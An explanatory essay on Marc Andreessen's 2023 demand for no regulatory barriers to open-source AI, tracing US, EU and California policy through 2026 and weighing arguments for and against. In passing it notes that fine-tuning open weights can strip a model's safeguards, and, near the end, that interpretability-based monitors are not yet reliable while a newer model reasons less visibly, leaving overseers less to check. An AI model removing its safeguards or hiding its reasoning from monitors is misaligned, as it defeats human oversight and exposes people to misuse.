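# Marc Andreessen's Call for No Regulatory Barriers to Open-Source AI

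## What Andreessen proposed, and in what words

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned venture capitalist. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the first widely used graphical web browser. He later co-founded Netscape, which sold a commercial browser, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z that invests in AI companies. On 6 June 2023, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on the firm's website. The essay closes with a five-point plan, and the third point, on open-source AI, includes the sentence "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever."

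Washington had no AI law at the time, but lawmakers had begun to discuss one. Three weeks before the essay came out, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate panel that the government might require licences and tests for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke such licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. On the day the essay came out, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers in February and that had appeared online in full within days. They complained that it was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", as quoted by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers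 from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). Explaining later that month why he had written the essay, Andreessen said that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

According to a disclaimer at the foot of the essay, its views are Andreessen's and not a16z's. His position is not far from the firm's, though, since he pledges in the closing lines that "My firm and I" will back the engineers who build AI.

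### Weights, open weights and open source

Altman's licences and the senators' letter both bear on who may hold a model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights, some fairly standard code and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning may undo the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.

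A closed model runs on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners. The developer can monitor users' requests, cut off an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can do none of these things with the copies that other people run.

Strictly defined, open-source AI is a narrower category of AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. The term comes from software, where it describes public source code with no restrictions on use, modification or redistribution. It doesn't fit AI models neatly, because they are made from data and training as well as code. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run open models and discuss them on the forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that some users call a model open source only if its developer publishes the training code and datasets along with the weights.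 Others thought it was a mistake to apply a definition made for software to every component of an AI system. A more pragmatic group cared little about the label and asked how much freedom a model gave them in practice.

In everyday use, "open" has a looser meaning than its strict definition. Most models that people call "open" simply let users download the weights for free, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), and many have licences that forbid particular uses, which traditional open source does not allow.

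The scope of any open-source exemption, including the one Andreessen proposed, depends on how open source is defined. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) shows how much official definitions differ. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover products that make money. Singapore's framework expects an open-source developer to supply all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. An American bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, mentions a possible exemption for open-source models but does not define them.

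Andreessen did not define the term either, and his essay never mentions weights. He wrote of "outstanding open source implementations proliferating by the day", which most naturally means open source in the loose sense, models and code that people could download and use. Under the strict definition, his exemption would have covered few of the models that worried the senators. It would not have covered LLaMA itself, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers.

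### The five points

Under the heading "What Is To Be Done?", Andreessen proposed the following:

1. Big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". They should not achieve regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules so that the rules protect them from competitors, and they should not get a government-protected cartel on the strength of "incorrect claims of AI risk".
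2. Startups should have the same freedom to build. The state should neither shield big companies from them nor give them assistance.
3. Open-source AI should "freely proliferate and compete with both big AI companies and startups", with no regulatory barriers.
4. Governments and the private sector should together use AI to strengthen society's defences against people who do bad things with it. They should also turn it on wider problems such as malnutrition, disease and climate.
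5. The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance", in the end inside China too. "We win, they lose", he wrote, borrowing Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War.

The first three points divide the industry into big companies, startups and open source, but these categories overlap. Meta was one of the biggest companies in the field and also the source of the best-known downloadable model at the time. It would have had the freedom in the first point and, if it had chosen to publish the model's weights openly, the exemption in the third. Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen was an early investor in Facebook, as Meta was formerly called, and a member of its board.

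In the last two points, Andreessen asked the state for a great deal, which is a little inconsistent with his refusal of any help to startups. He wanted government to stop deciding, or never start deciding, who may build AI. This was his real difference with Altman, who favoured licences for systems beyond a certain capability. Both men said they opposed regulatory capture, as Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*.

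Chinese laboratories can download an open model as easily as American students can, which raises the question of how the third point fits with the fifth. Ben Thompson asked Andreessen about this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, and Andreessen replied that he assumed Chinese espionage already gave Beijing more or less daily access to the work of Western laboratories.

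### The short form and the student clause

The words "to open source" in Andreessen's sentence specify what he wanted to exempt. If the sentence is shortened to "no regulatory barriers whatsoever", a reader who sees only that version will take it as a demand about all AI, including the closed models that OpenAI and Google run on their own servers.

That broad reading circulated from the start. Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen's Bold Plan To Save The World With Unrestricted AI* presented the essay as a call for AI companies in general to build without regulatory constraints. The essay partly supports this reading. Andreessen asked for speed and freedom for everyone in his first two points, and before them he argued at length against new AI restrictions of any kind. But he used the absolute wording, "no" and "whatsoever", only for open source. He set a condition for big companies, that they must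 not obtain rules that keep competitors out.

Other summaries kept the scope. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* refers to "barrier-free, open-source AI proliferation". Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a technology blogger, gave the third point as "no regulatory barriers to open source AI", omitting "whatsoever", which adds emphasis but doesn't change the meaning.

In his third point, Andreessen wrote that even when the companies' products win, the wide availability of open source is "a boon to students", wherever they live, if they hope to make AI systems or work with them. He added that open source will bring AI to everyone who can benefit, however little money they have. He was describing a side effect of leaving open source alone, not proposing that any school or government teach AI or pay for teaching it.

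Two other passages in the essay mention learning, but neither changes his proposal. Early on, Andreessen made a prediction about products, that every child will have a patient AI tutor. Later he cited "thousands of free online courses, books, papers, and videos" on building AI as evidence that the knowledge had already spread too far for a ban to work.

The third point, then, gives students permission to download open-source AI. The value of that permission depends on what other resources they have. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* notes that price is not the only obstacle, because computing power, skilled people and good data remain concentrated in a few laboratories.

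### The statement to the Senate

Andreessen restated his position to legislators four months later, at the 24 October 2023 session of the AI Insight Forums, which dealt with innovation. At these forums, senators heard from people in industry, research and advocacy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also submitted a paper, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), in which he thanked Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the Senate's AI Caucus for organising the session.

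Andreessen's written statement to the forum kept much of the substance of the June plan but dropped the "whatsoever" sentence. He instead asked that open-source development stay unregulated, and relied on existing criminal law to deal with misuse. He also called the claims of AI risk that might serve as cover for a cartel "speculative", where the June plan had called them "incorrect".

The new adjective, "speculative", is a weaker charge than "incorrect". Anyone who calls a claim incorrect should be able to show that it is false. A speculative claim may still be true, but nobody has yet produced the evidence. The second version is therefore easier to defend, but it leaves a senator more room to answer that governments often act on risks before anyone has proved them.

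The open-source passage changed mostly in tone. The June sentence sounded like a dare, while "stay unregulated" presents the demand as keeping things as they were. The demand itself hardly shrank, and in one respect it became clearer. In the essay, Andreessen wanted to protect open source but didn't say which activities around it should be free of rules, whereas in the statement he specified development and left misuse to criminal law.

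### What "no regulatory barriers" could mean

A legislator who wanted to turn the June sentence into law would have to decide what counts as a barrier. It could be a licence developers need before releasing a model, any legal duty on developers, their liability when someone is harmed, or a rule about how people use the model after release. Andreessen's two texts support some of these readings more than others.

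The case for the first is the strongest. Andreessen used the phrase "regulatory barriers" earlier in the essay, in a passage about "Baptists and Bootleggers", an economists' name for the alliance between sincere reformers and people who quietly profit from reform. He wrote that AI's bootleggers are chief executives who will make more money if such barriers protect them from "new startup and open source competition". A barrier in this sense is a barrier to entry, and a licence is the plainest example. He repeated the point in July, telling Fortune that the lobbying was meant to protect big companies from open source as well as from startups. Both the essay and the Senate statement rule out requiring a licence to release.

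It is harder to say whether duties on developers count as barriers. A law might require developers to test a model before release, publish the results, report large training runs or build in safeguards, and still let them publish the weights. One could argue that such a rule is a burden rather than a barrier. But a law that required developers to monitor a model's users or recall the model would in effect permit only closed models, because developers can do neither once copies have spread to other people's machines.

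Andreessen did not distinguish between cheap duties and ruinous ones. "Whatsoever" suggests that he would reject both, and the October request that development stay unregulated implies this more directly. He did expect testing. He told Stratechery that engineers build a thing, test it and then "figure out the containment methods for the risk", but he described this as what engineers do anyway, without a law requiring it.

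Andreessen says very little about liability in these texts. Suppose a fraudster fine-tunes an open-weight model and uses it to rob pensioners, who then sue the developer. Andreessen did not discuss civil claims of this kind in the essay. A court judgment after the harm is not a barrier to release in the ordinary sense, though fear of one might keep a small developer from publishing a model. His reliance on criminal law suggests that the fraudster should answer for the crime, but it does not follow that the developer should be immune, and Andreessen did not call for such immunity.

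Andreessen accepted rules on how people use AI. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, he wrote, and "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". He expected such bans to be rare because he knew of no proposed bad use that was still legal. People now call this approach use-based regulation, which means rules on what people do with AI instead of rules on building or releasing models.

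Rules on what a model may say fall somewhere in between. Andreessen conceded that "there is no absolutist free speech position" and that any technology that produces speech will have some restrictions. He then argued that such restrictions always grow, and urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". His objection applies to most content rules, whether the model is open or closed.

Across the two texts, Andreessen asks for freedom to build and publish open models, with the law reserved for people who misuse them. His firm later made this a general principle of regulating harmful use and leaving research and development alone. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, defended that principle in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

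## The policy record, 2023 to 2026

In late 2026, American developers could still publish model weights without a federal licence, which was a large part of what Andreessen had asked for. His influence on this outcome is unclear, because Meta, Nvidia, Mozilla and many academic researchers wanted the same thing for their own reasons.

Andreessen's influence would show most clearly in an official text that repeated his wording or adopted an idea that nobody else was pressing. A traceable channel, such as a filing, a meeting or a former colleague in the office that drafted a policy, would also be some evidence. So would a decision that officials changed after his firm objected, especially if they gave his reasons for the change. An outcome that dozens of other organisations also sought is weak evidence at best.

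### How a16z pressed its case

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report their largest training runs and told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. Andreessen sent Biden a letter on 3 November, ten days after his statement to the Senate forum. His business partner Ben Horowitz and allies including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, joined him in warning that the order's definitions were broad enough to burden small companies and open-source developers. The letter gave Andreessen a clear way to influence Biden's policy, but Biden had ordered the study before it arrived, and he left the reporting rule in place.

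In July 2024, the firm turned to electoral politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, whatever their party. Both men endorsed Donald Trump later that month, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, seven months before the endorsements, so their support does not appear to have changed his decision.

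In November 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement with the two most senior executives of Microsoft, the kind of big company that the June 2023 plan had warned about. The four asked lawmakers to aim rules at the misuse of AI, to protect startups' freedom to choose open-source models, and to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs. The last request is weaker than "no regulatory barriers whatsoever", because it would allow any rule that passed a cost-benefit test.

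In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It would be misleading to count all of this money as spending on open source, because the group's main cause is a single national AI law in place of separate state laws, and OpenAI's best models are closed.

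The most direct channel from a16z to the administration was Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at the firm. He became a senior White House adviser on AI policy in early 2025, some months before the administration published its AI plan.

### Decisions of 2024 and 2025

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, conducted the study that Biden ordered. It received more than 300 public comments, including from a16z, Meta and OpenAI, and published its report in July 2024. NTIA judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on publishing model weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government impose no restrictions for the time being, but collect evidence on marginal risk and prepare to act if that evidence showed greater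 danger. Marginal risk is the harm that an open model adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow.

NTIA postponed barriers to open-source AI, but its reasoning conflicts with Andreessen's call for no barriers "whatsoever". Meta had at least as strong a reason as a16z to want this result, since it had released its largest open-weight model a week earlier. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, so the interests of Meta and a16z are hard to separate.

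In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, so the rule placed no barrier on open models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

California came closer to imposing requirements on developers of open models. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for catastrophic harm. Open-source developers feared that the shutdown requirement would apply to copies on other people's machines, and Wiener amended the bill to exclude those copies.

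California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. a16z had campaigned hard against it, but so had Meta, Google, OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He did not mention open source. By his reasoning, a better bill might have covered more models, which is nearly the opposite of what Andreessen wanted.

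A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no exemption for open weights. The veto therefore delayed regulation and made the eventual barriers lower, and a16z, along with many others, can claim some of the credit.

The European Union, by contrast, put its exemption for open-source models into law, with limits beyond the one on commercial products. A developer who relies on it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable open models get hardly any relief, because the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

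France, Germany and the French developer Mistral had pushed for lighter rules in late 2023. a16z led a large investment in Mistral, but Mistral announced it in December 2023, just after negotiators reached a political deal on the Act. The timing gives little reason to think that a16z shaped the text.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the official text closest to Andreessen's position. In a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, the administration wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release belongs to the developer. Krishnan's job gives a16z a plausible way to have influenced the drafting. But the plan does not rule out all regulatory barriers, and it directs federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also promises startups and academics better access to computing power, a kind of state help that Andreessen had said startups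 should do without.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, administration officials also wanted American open models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones did. The plan added no barriers for American developers, and competition from China explains that at least as well as a16z's lobbying does.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The same competition led to the most serious talk of federal restrictions, in the summer of 2026. In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems and alarmed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials suspected that Moonshot had achieved this partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios,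 the White House's science and technology director, publicly accused the company of distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that were "stealing from our great companies".

The idea of adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, also resurfaced. According to SiliconANGLE, the department had considered adding several in 2025, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Listing might not have had that effect. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) later noted that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list in September 2026, when anyone could download its newest model.

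These threats concerned Chinese models, but Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the administration might restrict open models more generally. Two days before the industry's reply, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as wary of open weights. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, was among the critics who said that more scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Andreessen had made the same charge in 2023, but the argument is common in economics, and Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, had little need to take it from him.

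On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique and called for targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying.

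The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and accepted protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also asked for public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. a16z therefore signed a weaker demand than its co-founder had made in June 2023, presumably because far more companies could agree to it.

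Accounts differ on who organised the letter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had shepherded it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Constantin pointed out that these three leaders in closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) recorded that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

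Many signatories had their own commercial reasons for signing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explained that Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, whoever made the models. DoorDash, which signed later, was one of three companies that received document requests in a House investigation of American firms' use of Chinese models. a16z had invested in at least three of the other original signatories: Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Replit. Because so many large companies were advocating the same position, a16z's own contribution is nearly impossible to isolate.

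### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that his company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments.

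Amodei asked the government for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Mandatory testing is the condition most relevant to Andreessen's proposal. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that failed. If its developer had to keep the weights private, the test would work much like a licence, the barrier Andreessen had most plainly opposed. If the developer only had to publish the results, the test would be a light burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

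Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, criticised Anthropic's position in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), whose headline continues "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He particularly attacked the campaign against distillation, arguing that a developer who distils a model is learning from its answers. He thought AI companies were badly placed to call this theft after training on whatever they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, pirated books. He also doubted the charge that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 model for Kimi K3, because Fable 5 had been available for only a short time.

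Masnick's argument is a stronger objection to Bessent's talk of theft than to Amodei's position. Amodei wanted action on large, organised operations and agreed with the July letter that targeted legal and commercial measures were the way to deal with them. The argument also doesn't weaken the case for testing, which depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it.

### Where federal policy stood in December 2026

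The Trump administration had so far spared open models. Its executive order of 2 June did not compel companies to share information about their latest systems, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Officials then drew up a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced models for security testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported, citing three unnamed people, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described the exemption as covering open models from American companies.

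This is the closest federal policy has come to Andreessen's third point, with one set of expectations for the leading closed models and none for open ones. The news came eleven days after the July letter, which may have influenced the exemption, but officials may also have settled it earlier. They had another reason for it, since open models did not yet match the top American systems. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, which made the exemption easy to withdraw. At that time Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

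A House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the adoption of American open models and report on the risks of Chinese ones. It would reduce barriers only for American models, a distinction Andreessen had not made.

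By contrast, Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Unless the bill exempted open weights, the power to block releases would be the kind of barrier Andreessen wanted to rule out.

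Other bills targeted China. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April that the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A committee advanced the bill toward the full House within a week, according to the docket for the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them.

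The Senate's version of the annual defence bill has a similar ban for the Defense Department. Zhou reported that it names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and extends to "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from those developers' models. An American startup that fine-tuned a Chinese model could therefore lose the Pentagon as a customer. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still weighing additions to the bill on 3 December.

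Private companies remained free to use Chinese models. Zhou noted that by mid-October the administration had not put any developer on the Entity List over the distillation charges. In November, the Commerce Department instead restricted Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced American chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule limits the computing power available to Chinese developers but does not restrict the models they have already released, much as Amodei had recommended.

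On 20 November, the two House committees behind the investigation published their findings. Their chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers wanted. The headings of their recommendations include building an American alternative, knowing which models are running and imposing costs on "illicit extraction", but not a general ban. Federal barriers to private use of Chinese open models were postponed, while barriers to their use in government systems were moving through Congress.

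## The arguments for and against exempting open source

Andreessen argued that no open model should face a barrier of any kind, whereas Congress and the administration have mostly argued about particular models and countries. He gave four reasons in the June 2023 essay: regulation protects big companies, the law already punishes misuse, controlling AI would require a tyranny, and the West has to beat China. His firm later added that openness makes software more secure. Andreessen directed most of his reasons against AI regulation in general, so some support an exemption for open source better than others.

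### Who gains from regulation

In the "Baptists and Bootleggers" passage, Andreessen predicted that the profiteers would win, so AI regulation would produce a cartel even if the sincere reformers were right about the dangers. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, and he wrote that the same banks were now much larger.

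The example is weaker than it looks because several of those banks owed part of their growth to rivals they bought during the crisis, before Congress passed the Act, and because big banks lobbied against much of it. The lobbying over AI doesn't fit the theory very well either. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and all three signed the July 2026 letter defending open models. If regulation reliably protected the leading companies, we would expect more of them to have asked for it.

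A selfish motive doesn't make a rule wrong. Andreessen conceded in the essay that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and promised to consider their arguments on the merits. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at Baylor University, annotated a copy of the essay and complained that Andreessen went on impugning motives anyway. Andreessen had written that universities and think tanks pay people "to attack AI", and Jacobs followed one of the links to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

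Jacobs also turned the charge on Andreessen, arguing that he gets richer the more AI succeeds and never examined his own motives. Paris Marx, a technology critic, similarly complained in Disconnect that the essay would help push up the value of AI companies whether or not they kept their promises. Marx recalled that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. These are good reasons to check Andreessen's claims, but they don't refute them, just as his remarks about bootleggers don't refute Altman's.

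The argument holds up only on cost. A safety test that Google could easily afford could stop a university laboratory from publishing at all. This is a reason to exempt small developers, as Amodei also proposed, but not a reason to exempt Meta.

Defenders of open source can answer that open models from big companies help small companies too. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert and technology writer and investor Kevin Xu called open models the only counterweight to the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that broke Microsoft's hold on servers, and complained that Anthropic had weakened its most advanced model for customers who use it to improve another model. Their argument gives regulators a reason to favour open release whoever the developer is, but it doesn't show that the benefits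 of competition would outweigh every possible danger, as it would have to do to justify no regulatory barriers "whatsoever".

### Punishing misuse after the harm

Andreessen admitted that AI will make crime easier. But he argued that the law already forbids nearly every bad use of AI, so the state should prosecute the people who misuse it and not regulate the models.

Punishing offenders after the fact works reasonably well for fraud, where the police can often find the offender and a court can order repayment. It works badly when the harm is irreversible or the offender doesn't fear prison. Hackers who work for a hostile government rarely face an American court, and a terrorist may not expect to survive the attack. Governments don't always rely on punishment alone. American law forbids bioweapons and also requires laboratories to register before handling the most dangerous pathogens.

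Open release adds to the difficulty because the developer can't take the model back. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter conceded this and wrote that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They also pointed out that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't see.

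In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite at least as likely. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with easily obtained materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. A blanket exemption would treat biology the same as computer security, which is probably more favourable to defenders because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, although many owners install it late.

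A better reply from Andreessen's side is that an American rule wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Amodei accepted this, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thought Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until it does, an American rule can reduce only the danger that American open models add to what foreign ones already make possible.

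### Mathematics, code and chips

Andreessen wrote that plutonium is hard to obtain, but AI is "math and code", and the knowledge has already spread. To stop it, he argued, a government would have to monitor every computer and seize "rogue GPUs", the chips that run AI models. He concluded that such an oppressive state would leave no free society to protect.

This is a strong argument against a ban on all AI. It is also strong against recalling weights that people have already downloaded, because the police would have to search private machines for copies. It is much weaker against a rule on future releases, because training a frontier model from scratch takes so many specialised chips and so much money that only a few companies can do it. A regulator could easily find those companies and deal with their lawyers.

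Amodei's China policy depends on this scarcity. He argued that China can't make enough chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it gets American ones. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) favoured much harsher rules than Amodei's, calling for governments to stop frontier development altogether, but argued that this doesn't require a ban on open weights, data centres or AI in general. In danielms's view, current open models lag too far behind the frontier, and laboratories outside it lack the computing power to build much stronger models from them. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to want them spared, but the argument about computing power doesn't depend on that interest.

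Many laboratories may soon be able to build what only a handful can build today. Distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch, as Amodei himself stressed, and chips and training methods keep improving. A rule on a few developers would therefore give only temporary control, and its value would depend on whether defenders used that time to prepare.

This argument is also in tension with the one about cartels. If nobody can stop AI from spreading, it is hard to see how a licence could protect big companies from open source. Andreessen could answer that rules would drive out law-abiding developers while criminals carried on as before. That answer is consistent and quite plausible, but the objection is then that regulation is unfair and badly aimed. This is a more ordinary complaint than tyranny, and legislators can often address it with a narrower rule.

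### Many eyes and the black box

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, made the security argument to a Senate AI forum in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) described open source as the software world's version of peer review. Thousands or even millions of people examine the code, find its flaws and get them fixed quickly, while the flaws in a closed system may stay hidden for a long time. He argued that open AI should be secure for the same reason, and that this makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

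But nobody can read a model the way a programmer can follow another person's source code line by line, because a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Casado acknowledged that critics call AI models black boxes, but told the senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The letter to Biden, which Andreessen had signed a month earlier, contained almost the same sentence, and a16z later repeated it to the British Parliament.

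The claim was false. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this. Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. The page is from the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI, so it is not a neutral source, but it also reports concessions from the other side. Casado admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, called the sentence "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

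Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes questions the field has yet to answer. Amodei wrote in an essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes this line and accepts it as a description of a model's inner workings, but objects when the industry treats all of a model's behaviour as a mystery. For example, the general explanation for why a model produces text that resembles its prompt is well known.

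Two leading teams have since moved away from the goal of fully understanding models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues wrote in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. The team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into parts people can understand, but it now concentrates on safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Lindsey reported good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but the need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier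 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives people less to check.

Casado could have argued more modestly that outsiders can learn something useful from a model's weights without understanding the whole model. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent laboratory, on a small version of Meta's Llama. The model wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. Some of the most active positions during the model's answer were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed the positions for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. They could do this without Meta's help because Meta had published the weights.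 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

When open-source programmers find a flaw, they publish a corrected version, and most users eventually install it. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version too, but a criminal who prefers the faulty one will keep it. Lambert and Xu praised open models because engineers can train away behaviour they don't want, such as censorship, but criminals can remove safeguards in the same way.

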